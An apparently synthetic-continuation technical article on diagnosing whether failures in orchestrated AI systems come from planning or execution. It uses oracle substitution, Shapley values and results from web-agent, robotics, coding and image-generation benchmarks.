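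The error counts support that conclusion. GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page 34.2% of the time, and when it tried to open a web address directly, the page did not exist 32.0% of the time. In one run, a model that had to filter job listings for the "Safety department" clicked a button labeled "Safety", which led to a page about the company's safety practices.

Language models graded each run as a success or a failure, and the researchers agreed with 43 of the 50 final verdicts they checked. Even if every wrong verdict had marked a success as a failure, about half of the runs would still have failed, so grading errors alone can't explain the result.

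More seriously, some human steps may have been too broad for the executor. When GPT-5 nano split human steps into smaller ones, an otherwise unachievable step became achievable in 68% of cases for ordinary-language plans and 73% for structured ones. Some failures with human plans may therefore be capability gaps rather than pure execution faults. Overly broad steps can't fully explain the results, though, because the human plans still did better overall than the finer-grained plans in ordinary language. All three models are also small and date from 2025, and a stronger executor could make planning the larger problem.

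### Many plans can be right

Most of the human steps outside the 60.6% that matched perfectly were present in the model's plan but split up, so the figure understates how much of the planning was right. For example, one human plan had a step for adding the highest-rated activity to a wish list. The model's plan split this into finding the activity and opening its page, then clicking the button that saves it, which leads to the same wish list.

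Steps that were missing or only partly covered are better candidates for planning faults. For example, a human plan asked for Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015, but the model's plan asked for cars from before 2015, which drops the lower limit and excludes the last year. Missing and partly covered steps make up 9.9% of human steps for ordinary-language plans and 9.6% for structured ones, so the two formats are about equal by this count. The structured plans' advantage in perfect matches comes almost entirely from splitting fewer steps. A tenth of the steps is still a lot, because with three steps to a plan and faults scattered at random, about 27% of plans would contain at least one fault.

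When a run failed, Aghzal and colleagues let the model write a new plan using what it had learned from the website. Perfect matches with the human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in PDDL, yet the agents completed more steps and succeeded more often. Part of the drop may be an artifact, since a model that chose to continue from its last success was told to list only the remaining steps. Even so, the match score is a poor guide to repair, because it fell while the plans got better.

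Storing several acceptable plans for each task helps when there are only a few. But five steps that can happen in any order already allow 120 sequences, which are impractical to list by hand. It is easier to state which steps must come before others and accept every order that complies. Microsoft had a similar problem with web searches, because a page other than the expected one may contain equally good information. Its engineers stopped requiring the exact web address and compared the retrieved text and the final answer instead.

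*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades plans for 4,209 cases by whether they meet the task's requirements. A language model gives each plan a grade from 0 to 1 for reaching the goal, completeness, respecting constraints and logical consistency. A plan that differs from the reference solution is not an error if it is feasible and satisfies the constraints. This approach also works for tasks where the right plan is to refuse. GPT-5 refused 80% of the tasks with contradictory requirements but only 40% of those that lacked necessary information. However, the grading model sees the reference solution and could favor plans that resemble it.

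### Testing a plan by simulation

Another solution is to run the plan where execution is reliable. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 650 office procedures involving tools such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce. Each procedure comes with several sets of inputs and conditions, making 3,220 variants in all. In the "global" version of the test, the model writes a complete workflow in advance, and ordinary software then runs it on simulated tools. Because no language model is involved in execution, a failure almost always comes from the workflow.

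The main score is the average of two parts. The first compares the run with a reference run, including which tools it used and in what order, so it can penalize a valid alternative. The second checks that the run made all the required changes, such as creating a ticket, without duplicates or unwanted effects. Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning scored 55.8% on the first part and 64.0% on the second. Penalties for valid alternatives could account for some of the difference.

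Liu and colleagues also had models revise their workflows after seeing them run. Over three rounds, the average score of eight models rose by 6.2 percentage points. In the three models the researchers examined more closely, 92.6% of the gain came from workflows that were invalid at first, mostly because of a wrong argument in a tool call or a faulty reference to another step's output. Checks before execution could detect all the initial failures in the repaired workflows, and revision based on such checks alone achieved about three quarters of the gain in those three models. Developers can therefore find many planning and handoff faults without having a gold plan or running the workflow.

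*OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the orchestrator a task already divided into subtasks, along with a list of the dependencies between them. The orchestrator assigns the subtasks to agents and decides how much of each result to pass from one agent to another. A simulator then takes the place of the specialist agents. It calculates the quality of the result, the time taken and the number of tokens used, and averages quality, speed and token efficiency into one score.

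Quality depends on the information that reaches each subtask. If the plan doesn't pass on a result that a subtask needs, the simulator halves the quality of that input. It then takes the geometric mean of the inputs' qualities. Suppose the agent writing the electricity report's summary needs both the chart and a table of prices, but the plan doesn't include sending it the table. If both inputs were perfect and the simulator compressed nothing, the summary's quality would be √(1 × 0.5), or about 0.71. The loss carries over to any later subtask that uses the summary.

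Ren and colleagues compared the simulated scores of six models with the quality of their results in real runs and found a correlation of 0.816. The simulations used 1.3% of the tokens that the real runs used. Six models are very few for such a comparison, and leaving out one at a time gave correlations from 0.421 to 0.949.

An experiment on 20 tasks provides better evidence. The simulator proposed at most one extra handoff for each workflow, and the researchers changed nothing else. The average score in real runs rose from 3.75 to 4.15 out of 5. The simulator seems able to find forgotten handoffs, and these matter more in large jobs. The nine models tested forgot fewer than one handoff per plan on average with 10 subtasks, but the weakest forgot almost 23 with 100 subtasks.

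But *OrchBench* takes the division into subtasks as given. A plan with the wrong years would lose no points, because the simulator has no information about what the chart should show. *AgentOrch* would detect that kind of mistake, but it needs a reference run for every variant.

### When the plan is only part of the orchestrator's job

An orchestrator may also have to track the specialist's progress and decide when to move on, so a high planning score doesn't rule out an error by the orchestrator. *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, tests these abilities separately. Its 145 tasks require between one and ten movements, such as putting a carrot on a plate and then a spoon on a towel. The simulator checks the end state of every movement.

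The researchers first tested the orchestrators on still images, without moving a robot. The two best models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, divided 93.1% of the instructions into exactly the right movements. Keeping track of what was where in the scene was harder, with a best score of 70.8%.

In the full simulation, orchestrators that did not check the robot's work often moved on before a movement was complete and never returned to it, which caused between 32.6% and 43.4% of movements to fail. Adding a visual check reduced these failures to 3.4% and all orchestrator-related failures to 7.1%, although the figure was 13.8% for one system that also revised its plans. The planning score could not have revealed this fault, because the list of movements was usually right.

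Once the orchestrator checked the work, most failures came from the robot's controller, a trained model that turns camera images and a short instruction into motion. The researchers confirmed this by giving the controller the correct list of movements and having the simulator report when each was complete. The controller then succeeded in 29.6% of episodes, compared with about 25% under the best ordinary orchestrators. Perfect planning and checking would therefore have added less than five percentage points.

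*LADDER* also shows that testing a specialist only on short jobs can be misleading. The controller succeeded in 85.4% of tasks with a single movement. At that rate per movement, it would complete about 45% of tasks with five. It actually completed 11.1%, even when given the correct movements and a chance to retry. Longer tasks have more objects on the table, and a robot that keeps retrying one movement may never reach the next.

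The conclusion applies to that controller, not to robot arms in general. A system that used the same planning model but called ready-made operations such as "pick" and "place" succeeded in 40.1% of episodes. The simulator gave it exact depth information, which a real robot would have to estimate.

### Do agents follow their own plans?

A language model that both plans and acts can still depart from its own plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three models on household tasks in a text environment, two sets of web tasks and a set of software repairs. Each model wrote a plan, which the researchers gave to a general-purpose ReAct agent running on the same model. A program checked whether the agent's actions matched the planned steps in the right order, allowing extra actions in between.

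On three of the four sets of tasks, the agents kept to the plan in 12% to 45% of runs. (The paper's summary gives the lower end as 22%, but its detailed results include a model at 12.1% on software repairs.) On the fourth set, which consisted of web tasks, the range was 42% to 68%. Agents followed longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

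These figures are rough. On 100 household runs, the kappas between the program and two human annotators were 0.31 and 0.34. The kappa between the annotators was only 0.35, so people also find it hard to judge whether a run followed its plan. An agent that sensibly skips a step will fail under a standard that requires every step in order.

Following the plan did not guarantee success either. Oota and colleagues built several executors, each of which imposes a particular way of planning. With the model DeepSeek-V4, the step-by-step executor completed all its planned steps in every household task but succeeded in only 63% of the tasks. Full completion was easier for this executor because it could revise the remaining steps as it went along. A second executor, which divides the task into subgoals and hands them to workers, completed its full plan in just 37% of tasks but succeeded in 84%. An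 agent can therefore follow an inadequate plan faithfully, or reach the goal without finishing its plan. A developer who tried to repair the system only by raising fidelity to the plan would choose the executor that succeeded less often.

### Scoring without a reference

Writing references takes a lot of work, and a system in daily use receives tasks that nobody has written one for. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to judge runs without references. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. One judge scores plan quality, meaning whether the plan suits the goal and uses the right tools. Another scores plan adherence, meaning whether the agent's actions followed the plan.

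The researchers compared the judges with human annotators on 59 research tasks by an agent whose manager plans and delegates to a search agent.

| | Plan quality | Plan adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human scores | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Share of human-labeled errors found | 67% | 89% |
| Share of flagged errors that were real | 37% | 51% |
| Agreement between repeated runs (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) | 0.63 | 0.83 |

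The adherence judge did better than the plan-quality judge on every measure, probably because it has the plan recorded in the log as a reference, while the plan-quality judge has to infer what a good plan would have been. The plan-quality judge's results on individual errors are also uncertain, because only 15 of the 281 labeled errors concerned plan quality.

Planning may have been at fault more often than that small number suggests, because Jia and colleagues count the choice of an unsuitable tool separately, and 104 errors were of that kind. If the choice of specialist is part of the plan, many of these are planning faults. The same log could therefore appear to contain mostly execution faults or a large share of planning faults, depending on whether the developer counts that choice as planning.

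Oota and colleagues used a similar scoring scheme to test whether plans rated as better lead to more success. In the household tasks, plan quality and success were barely correlated, with coefficients from -0.06 to 0.18. DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged 2.84 out of 3 for both the general-purpose agent and the step-by-step executor, but the success rate was 48% for the agent and 64% for the executor. Most plans scored near the maximum, which left little variation in plan quality to correlate with success, and noise in the judge's scores would weaken any correlation further.

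Sun and colleagues got a more encouraging result by having three models revise their plans using the benchmark's criteria before acting. The models' results improved consistently on 400 tasks from two other benchmarks. Revision also gives a model more time to reason, which could explain part of the improvement. Still, this kind of experiment tests a plan score better than a correlation does, because a developer needs to know whether raising the score improves the system.

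## Substituting a correct intermediate output and running the rest

A developer can measure how much a correct plan would improve the final result by inserting one and letting the specialist carry it out. A low score for the plan doesn't show this. In the electricity example, the developer changes "2005 to 2015" to "2015 to 2025" in the instruction, and the chart generator draws the chart as usual. With an image generator, the correct plan would be an accurate description of the picture. The task and the specialist stay the same, so a consistent change in the score must come from the change in the plan.

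The opposite experiment keeps the orchestrator's plan and inserts a perfect execution of it. A person or a reliable program draws exactly the chart the plan describes, even if the plan has the wrong years. Drawing the chart the user wanted would correct both stages at once. Researchers often call the source of a correct plan or a perfect execution an "oracle".

### Four scores

Suppose a developer runs both substitutions, separately and together, on the same tasks and gets these mean scores:

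| | Specialist's own execution | Perfect execution |
|---|---|---|
| **Orchestrator's own plan** | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| **Correct plan** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Correct plans raise the score from 0.60 to 0.80, while perfect execution raises it only to 0.65. These gains estimate what a perfect orchestrator or a perfect specialist would add if the other component stayed the same. If both repairs take about the same effort, the developer should start with planning. The score of 1.00 for correct plans carried out perfectly is a check on the experiment, because a lower score would indicate a problem in the reference plans or the scoring.

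The four scores also let us check the formula a × b, which assumes that the specialist would do as well on corrected plans as on those the orchestrator got right. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each scored 1 or 0, and the specialist never rescues a bad plan. Then the orchestrator planned 65 tasks correctly, and the specialist completed 60 of those, or 92%. Given correct plans for all 100 tasks, the specialist completes 80. If these include the original 60, it completed only 20 of the 35 tasks whose plans needed correcting, or 57%. The tasks that the orchestrator planned badly were also harder to carry out. The formula ignores this difference, so it would have predicted a score of 0.92 with correct plans, well above the actual 0.80.

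In a longer pipeline, a developer can test each stage separately by giving it a correct input. *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (2026) does this for a system that turns chemical descriptions into formal plans for making a molecule, and also runs the stages in sequence on the model's own outputs. The tests with correct inputs measure what each stage can do on its own, while the sequential run includes the effects of errors passed from one stage to the next.

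### Dividing the credit

In the example, the two corrections together add 0.40 to the score, but separately they add only 0.20 and 0.05. The remaining 0.15 is the interaction between them: 1.00 − 0.80 − 0.65 + 0.60 = 0.15. It comes from the 15 tasks in which the plan was wrong and the specialist would have failed even with a correct one.

The credit for those tasks depends on the order of the corrections. Correcting the plan first credits planning and execution with 0.20 each. Correcting execution first credits planning with 0.35 and execution with 0.05. Averaging the two orders gives planning 0.275 and execution 0.125.

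This average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide a group's joint gains among its members. The shares always add up to the total gain, and a component whose correction never changes the score has a share of zero. With two components, the method splits the interaction equally, so planning's share is its own 0.20 plus half of the 0.15 interaction, or 0.275.

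The equal split is a convention for sharing credit, and no single repair produces the gain of 0.275. Correcting the plans adds 0.20 with the present specialist and 0.35 with a perfect one, and 0.275 is the average of the two. Different systems can also have the same shares. If correct plans alone had scored 0.875 and perfect execution alone 0.725, the shares would still be 0.275 and 0.125, but the gain from each repair would not depend on the other. A developer choosing the next repair should therefore look at the four scores before looking at the averages.

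Each additional component doubles the number of combinations. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five parts of an agent: planning, tool use, reasoning, reflection and memory. The experiments compared the agent with and without each part, so a negative Shapley value means that adding the part lowered accuracy on average, whether or not its output was correct. On 100 mathematical word problems, planning had a Shapley value of −0.057. But adding it to the other four parts cut accuracy from 42% to 24%, a much larger loss than the average suggests.

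*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) reports a more favorable result for the method: combining modules with high Shapley values led to predictable gains. The two results are compatible because an average can show which modules are generally useful even if it poorly predicts how a particular combination will perform.

### Repairing an image-captioning system by hand

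The image-captioning study by Nushi and colleagues is an early and detailed example of this approach. Earlier researchers had replaced whole components with people to find out how much each component limited a system. Nushi and colleagues instead had people edit the output of the existing components, to estimate the effect of improvements that a developer might actually make.

Crowd workers first rated the system's captions for 1,000 images. In other tasks, workers corrected one component's output, the researchers fed the corrected output back into the system, and workers rated the new captions. For the detector, workers added or removed objects and activities from its list of words. For the language model, they marked captions that were implausible or badly written, and the researchers removed these. Workers did this without seeing the image, because the language model doesn't receive it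 either. For the reranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions. The corrections and ratings cost $1,850 in total.

| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The reranker comes last, so a worker correcting it by choosing among its captions could avoid one that an earlier component had spoiled. The gain from this correction, which surprised the designers, therefore doesn't mean that the reranker had caused most of the bad captions. The correction could help only when the top ten captions included a satisfactory one, which was true of 80.8% of the images.

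The small gain for the language model may be an underestimate. The model produced 500 captions per image, too many for people to check, so workers examined only those that reached the reranker's top ten. They also removed bad captions without writing better ones. A better language model might have produced good captions that the old one never did.

Nushi and colleagues describe three obstacles to assigning blame in such a system. One is that quality is a matter of degree. A list of words may be mostly right, and a caption may be accurate but vague. Workers therefore rated several qualities from 1 to 5, which revealed a trade-off that a single pass/fail score would hide. Correcting the detector raised the average accuracy rating from 3.67 to 4.04 but lowered the language rating from 4.51 to 4.43.

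Another obstacle is that several components can contribute to the same error. For example, one caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had listed the word with a low score, the language model had used it in an unlikely sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. To detect such cases, a developer has to correct components together as well as separately. Across the whole set of images, the three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the joint gain of 29.1, so an average can show almost no interaction even when components interact in individual captions.

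A repair can also make the output worse, as with the teddy bear in glasses. When workers corrected only the detector's list of activities, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. The language model could not always write a sensible sentence with the corrected words and produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office". The drop was only seven images and could be due to chance, but the examples show how a correct input can cause a new error.

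### When a correct part makes the result worse

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, give a more general account of this problem. They study systems in which one trained model passes its output to another, and they divide the second model's avoidable error into three parts:

- Upstream error remains even if the second model makes the best possible use of what it receives.
- Approximation error arises because the second model is of a kind that cannot make the best use of its input.
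- Estimation error arises because the second model has learned from limited data and has not found the best solution available to it.

An improvement to the first model can increase any of these. For example, a model trained to tell cats from dogs might get better by representing all dogs alike. A second model that uses this representation to identify breeds would then do worse. Wu and colleagues show that such losses can persist even after developers retrain the second model. The specialist usually isn't retrained for a substitution run, so a poor result with correct plans may overstate the loss that would remain after retraining.

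A partly correct input can also produce worse results than the original. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B answered 55.4% of one set of planning questions correctly without help. Partial evidence about the answer lowered this to 36.9%, while complete evidence raised it to 70.0%. A developer who tested only the partial correction would have concluded that better information did not help.

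*PartInstruct* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from robotics. Its benchmark includes tasks such as turning a bottle so that its cap faces a certain way. A model that can interpret images issues one instruction at a time, such as grasping the bottle by a particular part, and a learned controller moves the robot arm. To isolate the effect of planning, the researchers replaced the controller with a motion planner that carries out each instruction reliably, and all three planning models did worse.

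| Planning model | Success with learned controller | Success with reliable motion planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.1% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22.4% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31.7% | 22.6% |

Yin and colleagues think the reason is that the motion planner finishes every instruction, even a wrong one. By the time it finishes, the scene may have changed too much for the planning model to recover. The learned controller instead works on an instruction for a fixed number of steps, such as 22 for a rotation, before the planning model looks at the scene again, so a wrong instruction may do little damage before the model corrects it.

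The experiment made the movements more reliable, but it also changed when the planning model could revise its plan. If the reliable motion planner had stopped at the same intervals as the controller, the comparison would have shown the effect of better movements more directly.

The opposite substitution also gave a strange result. With correct instructions, the learned controller succeeded only 21.0% of the time, less often than with instructions from any of the three planning models. The difference from GPT-4o may be due to chance, but the difference from Gemini 2.0 Flash is more than ten percentage points. Yin and colleagues do not explain the result. Perhaps a robot following a prepared list cannot retry a failed grasp, while a model that observes the scene can repeat the instruction.

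Taken at face value, these results suggest that repairing either stage alone would make the robot worse. But even the best combination failed more than two-thirds of the time, so a developer should not conclude that both stages are sound. Either the stages have to improve together, or the substitutions changed something besides the faults.

### The same executor for every planner

*Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a perfect executor in a more controlled way. In the paper, "System 2" means a robot's high-level planner, and "System 1" means the part that carries out the planner's instructions. Every planner in the benchmark uses the same rule-based System 1, which moves objects by changing their positions directly in the simulator, so differences in the planners' results can't come from differences in motor skill.

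The researchers also made some actions fail on purpose, so that planners still had to notice failures and recover from them. Across 870 tasks in two simulators, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 50.5% of the tasks in one and 35.1% in the other. In 58.6% of its failed runs, it ran out of allowed actions. Execution was reliable apart from the planned failures, so most of this shortfall must come from the planner's side, including how well it interprets images and checks its progress.

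In an additional experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3.8-27B software that checked the result of each action and helped the model recover from failures. In one simulator, switching this software off reduced success on the failure-recovery tasks from 65.4% to 21.5%, while success on routine tasks rose slightly, from 36.0% to 38.0%. The planned failures matter because, with an executor that never failed, the model would have seemed to manage just as well without the checks.

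This design compares planners fairly, but it doesn't estimate how much of a real robot's failure rate comes from execution. That estimate would require running the same tasks with a real or learned controller and with a perfect replacement that returned control to the planner at the same points. *PartInstruct* attempted this harder comparison but did not keep the timing of those returns constant.

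### Correcting one part of a plan

A plan often contains several decisions, and some may be right when others are wrong. An instruction to the chart generator might name the right column but the wrong years. Replacing the whole instruction would show that it was at fault, but not which part was wrong.

In *From Outcomes to Components*, Ye and Hu (2026) corrupted records in a traffic model and a database, then asked language models to propose repairs. They separate two decisions in each proposal: which records to change (the target) and what change to make (the update). The models saw only aggregate evidence, such as traffic counts or report totals, so they had to infer which records were wrong.

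Ye and Hu knew the correct repair because they had planted the fault. They ran four versions from the same starting state: the proposal, the proposal with the correct target, the proposal with the correct update, and the fully correct repair. They then calculated each version's recovery rate, which measures how much of the damage it removed. A rate of 1 matches the correct repair, 0 means no improvement, and a negative rate means more damage.

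In 54 traffic repairs, the models found only a small part of the affected trips, and the average recovery rate was 0.113. Correcting the update alone raised it to 0.206, and searching for the best possible update to the chosen records raised it to 0.437. Correcting the target records while keeping the model's own update raised it to 0.794. The models had often chosen a useful change but applied it to too few records.

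In the database repairs, by contrast, correcting only the update made 17 of 108 repairs worse, and in all 17 the model had selected records that needed no repair. In one case, a planted fault had increased the amounts in 21,233 records. The model selected 85,988 records, including all the affected ones, and reduced their amounts by 7.7%, when the correct reduction was 25.4%. Applying the correct reduction to the model's selection would restore the damaged records but do much more harm to the other 64,755, because the model's smaller reduction had limited the effect of its selection error.

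Another of these repairs shows that a Shapley value can be misleading. The proposal had a recovery rate of 0.055. The rate was 0.051 with only the target corrected, −0.008 with only the update corrected, and 1.000 with both corrected. Neither correction is useful without the other, and correcting the update alone makes the result worse, even though its Shapley share of 0.443 makes it seem like a good candidate for repair.

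These results depend on having one correct repair for comparison. Ye and Hu note that another valid repair could have different effects. Naturally occurring faults often have several valid repairs, so a developer should test more than one where possible.

### When a substitution is valid

Substitution only works if there is an intermediate output that someone can read and edit. Nushi and colleagues required components with clear boundaries and inputs and outputs that people could interpret. A written plan usually qualifies. If the orchestrator passes on a long list of numbers that only another model can use, nobody can write a correct version by hand. If a single model plans and acts without recording a plan, there is no intermediate output to replace. All the runs in a comparison also have to start from the same state, which is difficult if the first run has already sent an email or changed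 a database.

The replacement should correct the fault and change nothing else. A person asked to write a correct plan may also make it longer, clearer or better suited to the specialist, and the gain would then include the effect of better writing. Changing only the years in an instruction avoids this problem. When the whole plan is wrong, such a small edit isn't possible, but researchers can compare the correct plan with a sham plan of similar length and style. The replacement can also be less suitable than the original. Some steps in the human plans for web agents, for example, may have been too broad.

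Extra information is a subtler problem. In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents correct versions of five kinds of information that they normally have to find or work out. Without help, the agents solved 23.2% of bug-fixing tasks. Telling them where to edit the code raised this to 37.1%, and giving them tests that reproduced the bug raised it to 67.3%. With all five kinds of information, the success rate across all task types was at least 97% in each of four model-benchmark pairings. The gains overlap, since adding the five separate gains on bug-fixing tasks to the original rate would give 118.3%.

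The large gain from the tests may mean that agents are bad at working out what a correct solution must do. But descriptions of software problems are often vague, so the correct tests may also have supplied requirements that the description didn't mention. An orchestrator that lacks such information has not committed a planning fault. When Li and colleagues replaced the tests with a written summary of the requirements, the gain fell by only 4%, so the agents were probably not just copying details from the test code. The summary could still contain requirements that were missing from the original task.

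Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a stronger agent wrote its own tests without seeing the correct ones, and a weaker agent then used them. The weaker agent's success rate rose by 19 to 28 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. A sufficiently capable agent could therefore find much of the missing information, so the weaker agent's failure to find it can reasonably count as a fault.

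Finally, the specialist has to be able to use the substituted plan. If it has adapted to its orchestrator's usual plans, including their mistakes, it may handle an unfamiliar one badly. It may also ignore the plan. Li and colleagues told their agents to trust the supplied information completely, which makes the information's effect easier to measure, but agents without that instruction might benefit less.

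The choice of executor can make a large difference. Oota and colleagues found that replacing a general-purpose executor with one designed for a particular kind of planning raised success on household tasks from 48% to 92%. Some of that gain may come from extra attempts, because the best executor tried several plans and chose the most promising result. Still, the general-purpose agents followed their own plans in only a minority of these runs. If a correct plan fails to improve the score, a developer should check whether the executor followed it before concluding that the original plan was good enough.

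## A worked case: wrong plan or unfaithful image generator

A request for "a cat on the left of a dog" can go wrong because the plan puts the cat on the right, or because the image generator ignores a correct plan. *The Plan, Not the Decoder* (Gonuguntla, 2026) examines which happens more often in the image model GoT-R1 (Duan, Fang et al., 2025). Before drawing, GoT-R1 writes a short plan that names each object and gives the coordinates of its box. A program can check the plan against the request by comparing the centers of the boxes, and check the picture against the plan by locating the objects in the picture.

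GoT-R1 uses a single model to write the plan and draw the picture, and trains it to follow its own plans. The training reward multiplies four scores: how well the plan matches the prompt, how well the picture matches the plan, how well the picture matches the prompt, and general image quality. The score for following the plan measures the overlap between each planned box and the box around the object in the picture (their shared area divided by the total area they cover). High plan fidelity in GoT-R1 is therefore partly a result of training. A language model paired with a separately trained image generator may not have it, so findings about GoT-R1 don't necessarily apply to such a pair.

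Duan and colleagues also found that rewarding only the match between picture and plan made the model worse at spatial relations. Its score fell from 0.214 to 0.008 because nothing in the reward kept the plans faithful to the prompts.

### Scoring the two stages

Gonuguntla ran the 1-billion-parameter version of GoT-R1 on 300 prompts about spatial relations from T2I-CompBench++, a standard benchmark for pictures of several objects. An object detector found the objects in each picture.

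| Measurement | Result | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|
| Plan has the relation the prompt asked for | 79.7% | 192 prompts with a directional relation and two usable boxes |
| Picture has the relation in the plan | 93.8% | Pictures drawn from the model's own plans |
| Picture has the relation the prompt asked for | 75.0% | All 300 prompts |

Multiplying the first two figures gives 0.797 × 0.938, about 0.748, which is almost exactly the observed 0.750. This suggests that most failures begin in the plan, but the match is partly luck, because the figure for plans covers 192 prompts and the figure for pictures covers 300. A stricter check, which also rejects plans with fewer than two recognizable objects, passed 76.3% of all 300 plans. With that figure, the product is only 0.716.

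Errors can also cancel. If the plan puts the cat on the wrong side and the drawing stage reverses the layout, the picture is right. If every departure from a plan reversed the relation, cancellation would add 0.203 × 0.062, or about 0.013, to the predicted success rate, though missed detections would lower it.

The drawing stage receives the prompt as well as the plan, so it could silently repair bad plans. It seems to do so rarely, because it depends much more on the plan than on the prompt. Without a plan, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 45.3%, and many pictures lacked one of the objects. In a separate test on prompts about color, Gonuguntla swapped the two colors in the plan and left the prompt unchanged. The share of objects with the right color fell from 78.8% to 56.1%.

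### Four ways of improving the plan

If bad plans cause most of the failures, better plans should produce better pictures. Gonuguntla tried four changes, none of which required retraining the model:

- Check and resample: a program compares the plan with the prompt, and the model writes a new plan if the first one fails, with up to five retries. This produced a valid plan for 48 of the 71 prompts whose first plan failed. Writing a plan takes about 5 seconds and drawing a picture about 18, so the check is cheap.
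- Minimal repair: the program swaps the coordinates of the two boxes and leaves the wording alone. It could repair 40 of the 71 failed plans in this way.
- Geometric repair: the program keeps the objects, the wording and the sizes of the boxes, but moves the boxes so that their centers have the right relation and are a set distance apart.
- Full replacement: the model draws from a newly constructed plan that has the right relation and large, well-separated boxes.

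To test each change, Gonuguntla compared two pictures for every prompt, made with and without the change from the same random seed. A prompt scores +1 if only the new picture is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 if there is no difference. If the change had no effect, the signs would be arbitrary. The test therefore flips them at random 10,000 times, and the p-value is the share of those trials in which the average difference is at least as large as the real one. A paired test like this can detect smaller effects than a comparison of two separate groups, because it removes much of the variation caused by differences in prompt difficulty.

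| Change to the plan | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in points (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check and resample | 77.3% | 82.3% | 5.0 (2.3 to 8.0) | 0.0007 |
| Minimal repair | 75.0% | 81.0% | 6.0 (1.0 to 11.0) | 0.021 |
| Geometric repair | 75.0% | 85.7% | 10.7 (6.7 to 14.7) | below 0.0001 |
| Full replacement, clean boxes | 75.0% | 88.3% | 13.3 (8.3 to 18.3) | 0.0001 |

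The baseline for check and resample is different because it used freshly written plans rather than stored ones. The gap between minimal and geometric repair is less certain than it looks. Averaged over three random seeds, minimal repair reached 83.4% and geometric repair 84.9%, compared with 75.1% for the original plans and 89.0% for full replacement.

All four gains support repairing the plan first. But 75 of the 300 pictures were wrong at the start, and 35 were still wrong after full replacement. Those 35 had correct plans with boxes that were easy to draw, so their failures must come from something other than the plan, such as the drawing stage or the detector. Gonuguntla calls the plan the bottleneck, which is a reasonable guide to what to repair first, but it would be wrong to attribute nearly all the failures to planning.

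### Correct plans or easier pictures?

Full replacement may overstate the number of planning faults because, besides correcting the relation, it moves the boxes apart, which could help even when the original plan was right. *OverLayBench* (2025), a benchmark for generating images from layouts, shows that large overlaps between boxes make the images worse. A detector may also locate two objects more easily when they are far apart.

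The model's own plans show the same pattern. 49% of the pictures were right when the centers of the boxes were less than 0.1 apart on a normalized scale, and all were right when the centers were at least 0.45 apart. The average distance was 0.26 in the model's own plans and 0.54 in the replacements, and at equal distances the replacements did no better. However, the prompts that lead the model to place objects far apart may be easier.

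Geometric repair separates the two effects. In the 39 plans with the wrong relation, correcting it raised accuracy by 64.1 percentage points, or 25 more correct pictures. In the 153 plans that already had the right relation, moving the boxes apart added only three to five points, too little to rule out chance. Increasing the target distance from 0.2 to 0.4 or 0.6 did not improve accuracy further. Correcting the relation therefore accounted for about three quarters of the 32 pictures gained by geometric repair. Those 25 pictures are a third of the original 75 failures, a more cautious estimate of the harm done by wrong relations than the gain from full replacement.

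Gonuguntla also tried correct replacement plans with boxes sampled from the model's own plans, including overlaps. These gained only 3.0 points with brief wording and 5.3 with longer wording, and neither gain was statistically significant. If correcting the relation matters most, they should have gained about eight points. Chance could explain the shortfall, since the interval for the brief plans runs from −3.0 to 8.7. A box borrowed from another plan may also be the wrong shape for its new object.

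The replacement plans are some evidence that a separate planner could work with this drawing stage. Gonuguntla measured how probable each plan's wording was according to GoT-R1, on a logarithmic scale where higher means less probable. The average was 0.52 for the model's own plans and 3.16 for the longer replacements with clean boxes, yet those replacements produced correct pictures 87.0% of the time. Imitating the model's own style and boxes brought no improvement, so the drawing stage evidently does not need plans in a familiar style.

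That makes it plausible that another model could write plans for GoT-R1, but it is weaker evidence about image generators not trained to follow such plans. Gonuguntla notes that in *Think in Strokes, Not Pixels* (2026), adding an external planner without further training made the image model's results worse.

### Testing the metric with a known corruption

All these scores depend on the detector, so Gonuguntla tested it by swapping the two boxes in each plan, which visibly reverses the layout of the picture. A sound metric should then give a much lower score, and the detector's accuracy score fell from 0.750 to 0.477. It did not fall further partly because some relations, such as "next to", remain true after a swap.

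Gonuguntla gave the same pictures to a judge based on BLIP, a model that answers questions about images. The judge answered questions such as "Is the X on the left of the Y?", and the score it gave rose from 0.618 to 0.681 when the layout was reversed. A developer relying on that score would have concluded that the reversal improved the pictures, but the judge tends to answer "yes" whatever the layout is.

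Five people then rated 240 of the pictures. The detector agreed with the majority on 81% of them and the BLIP judge on 57%, which is close to chance. Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model that answers questions about images, also passed the box-swap test and agreed with the raters on 84%, but it could score only 207 of the 300 prompts.

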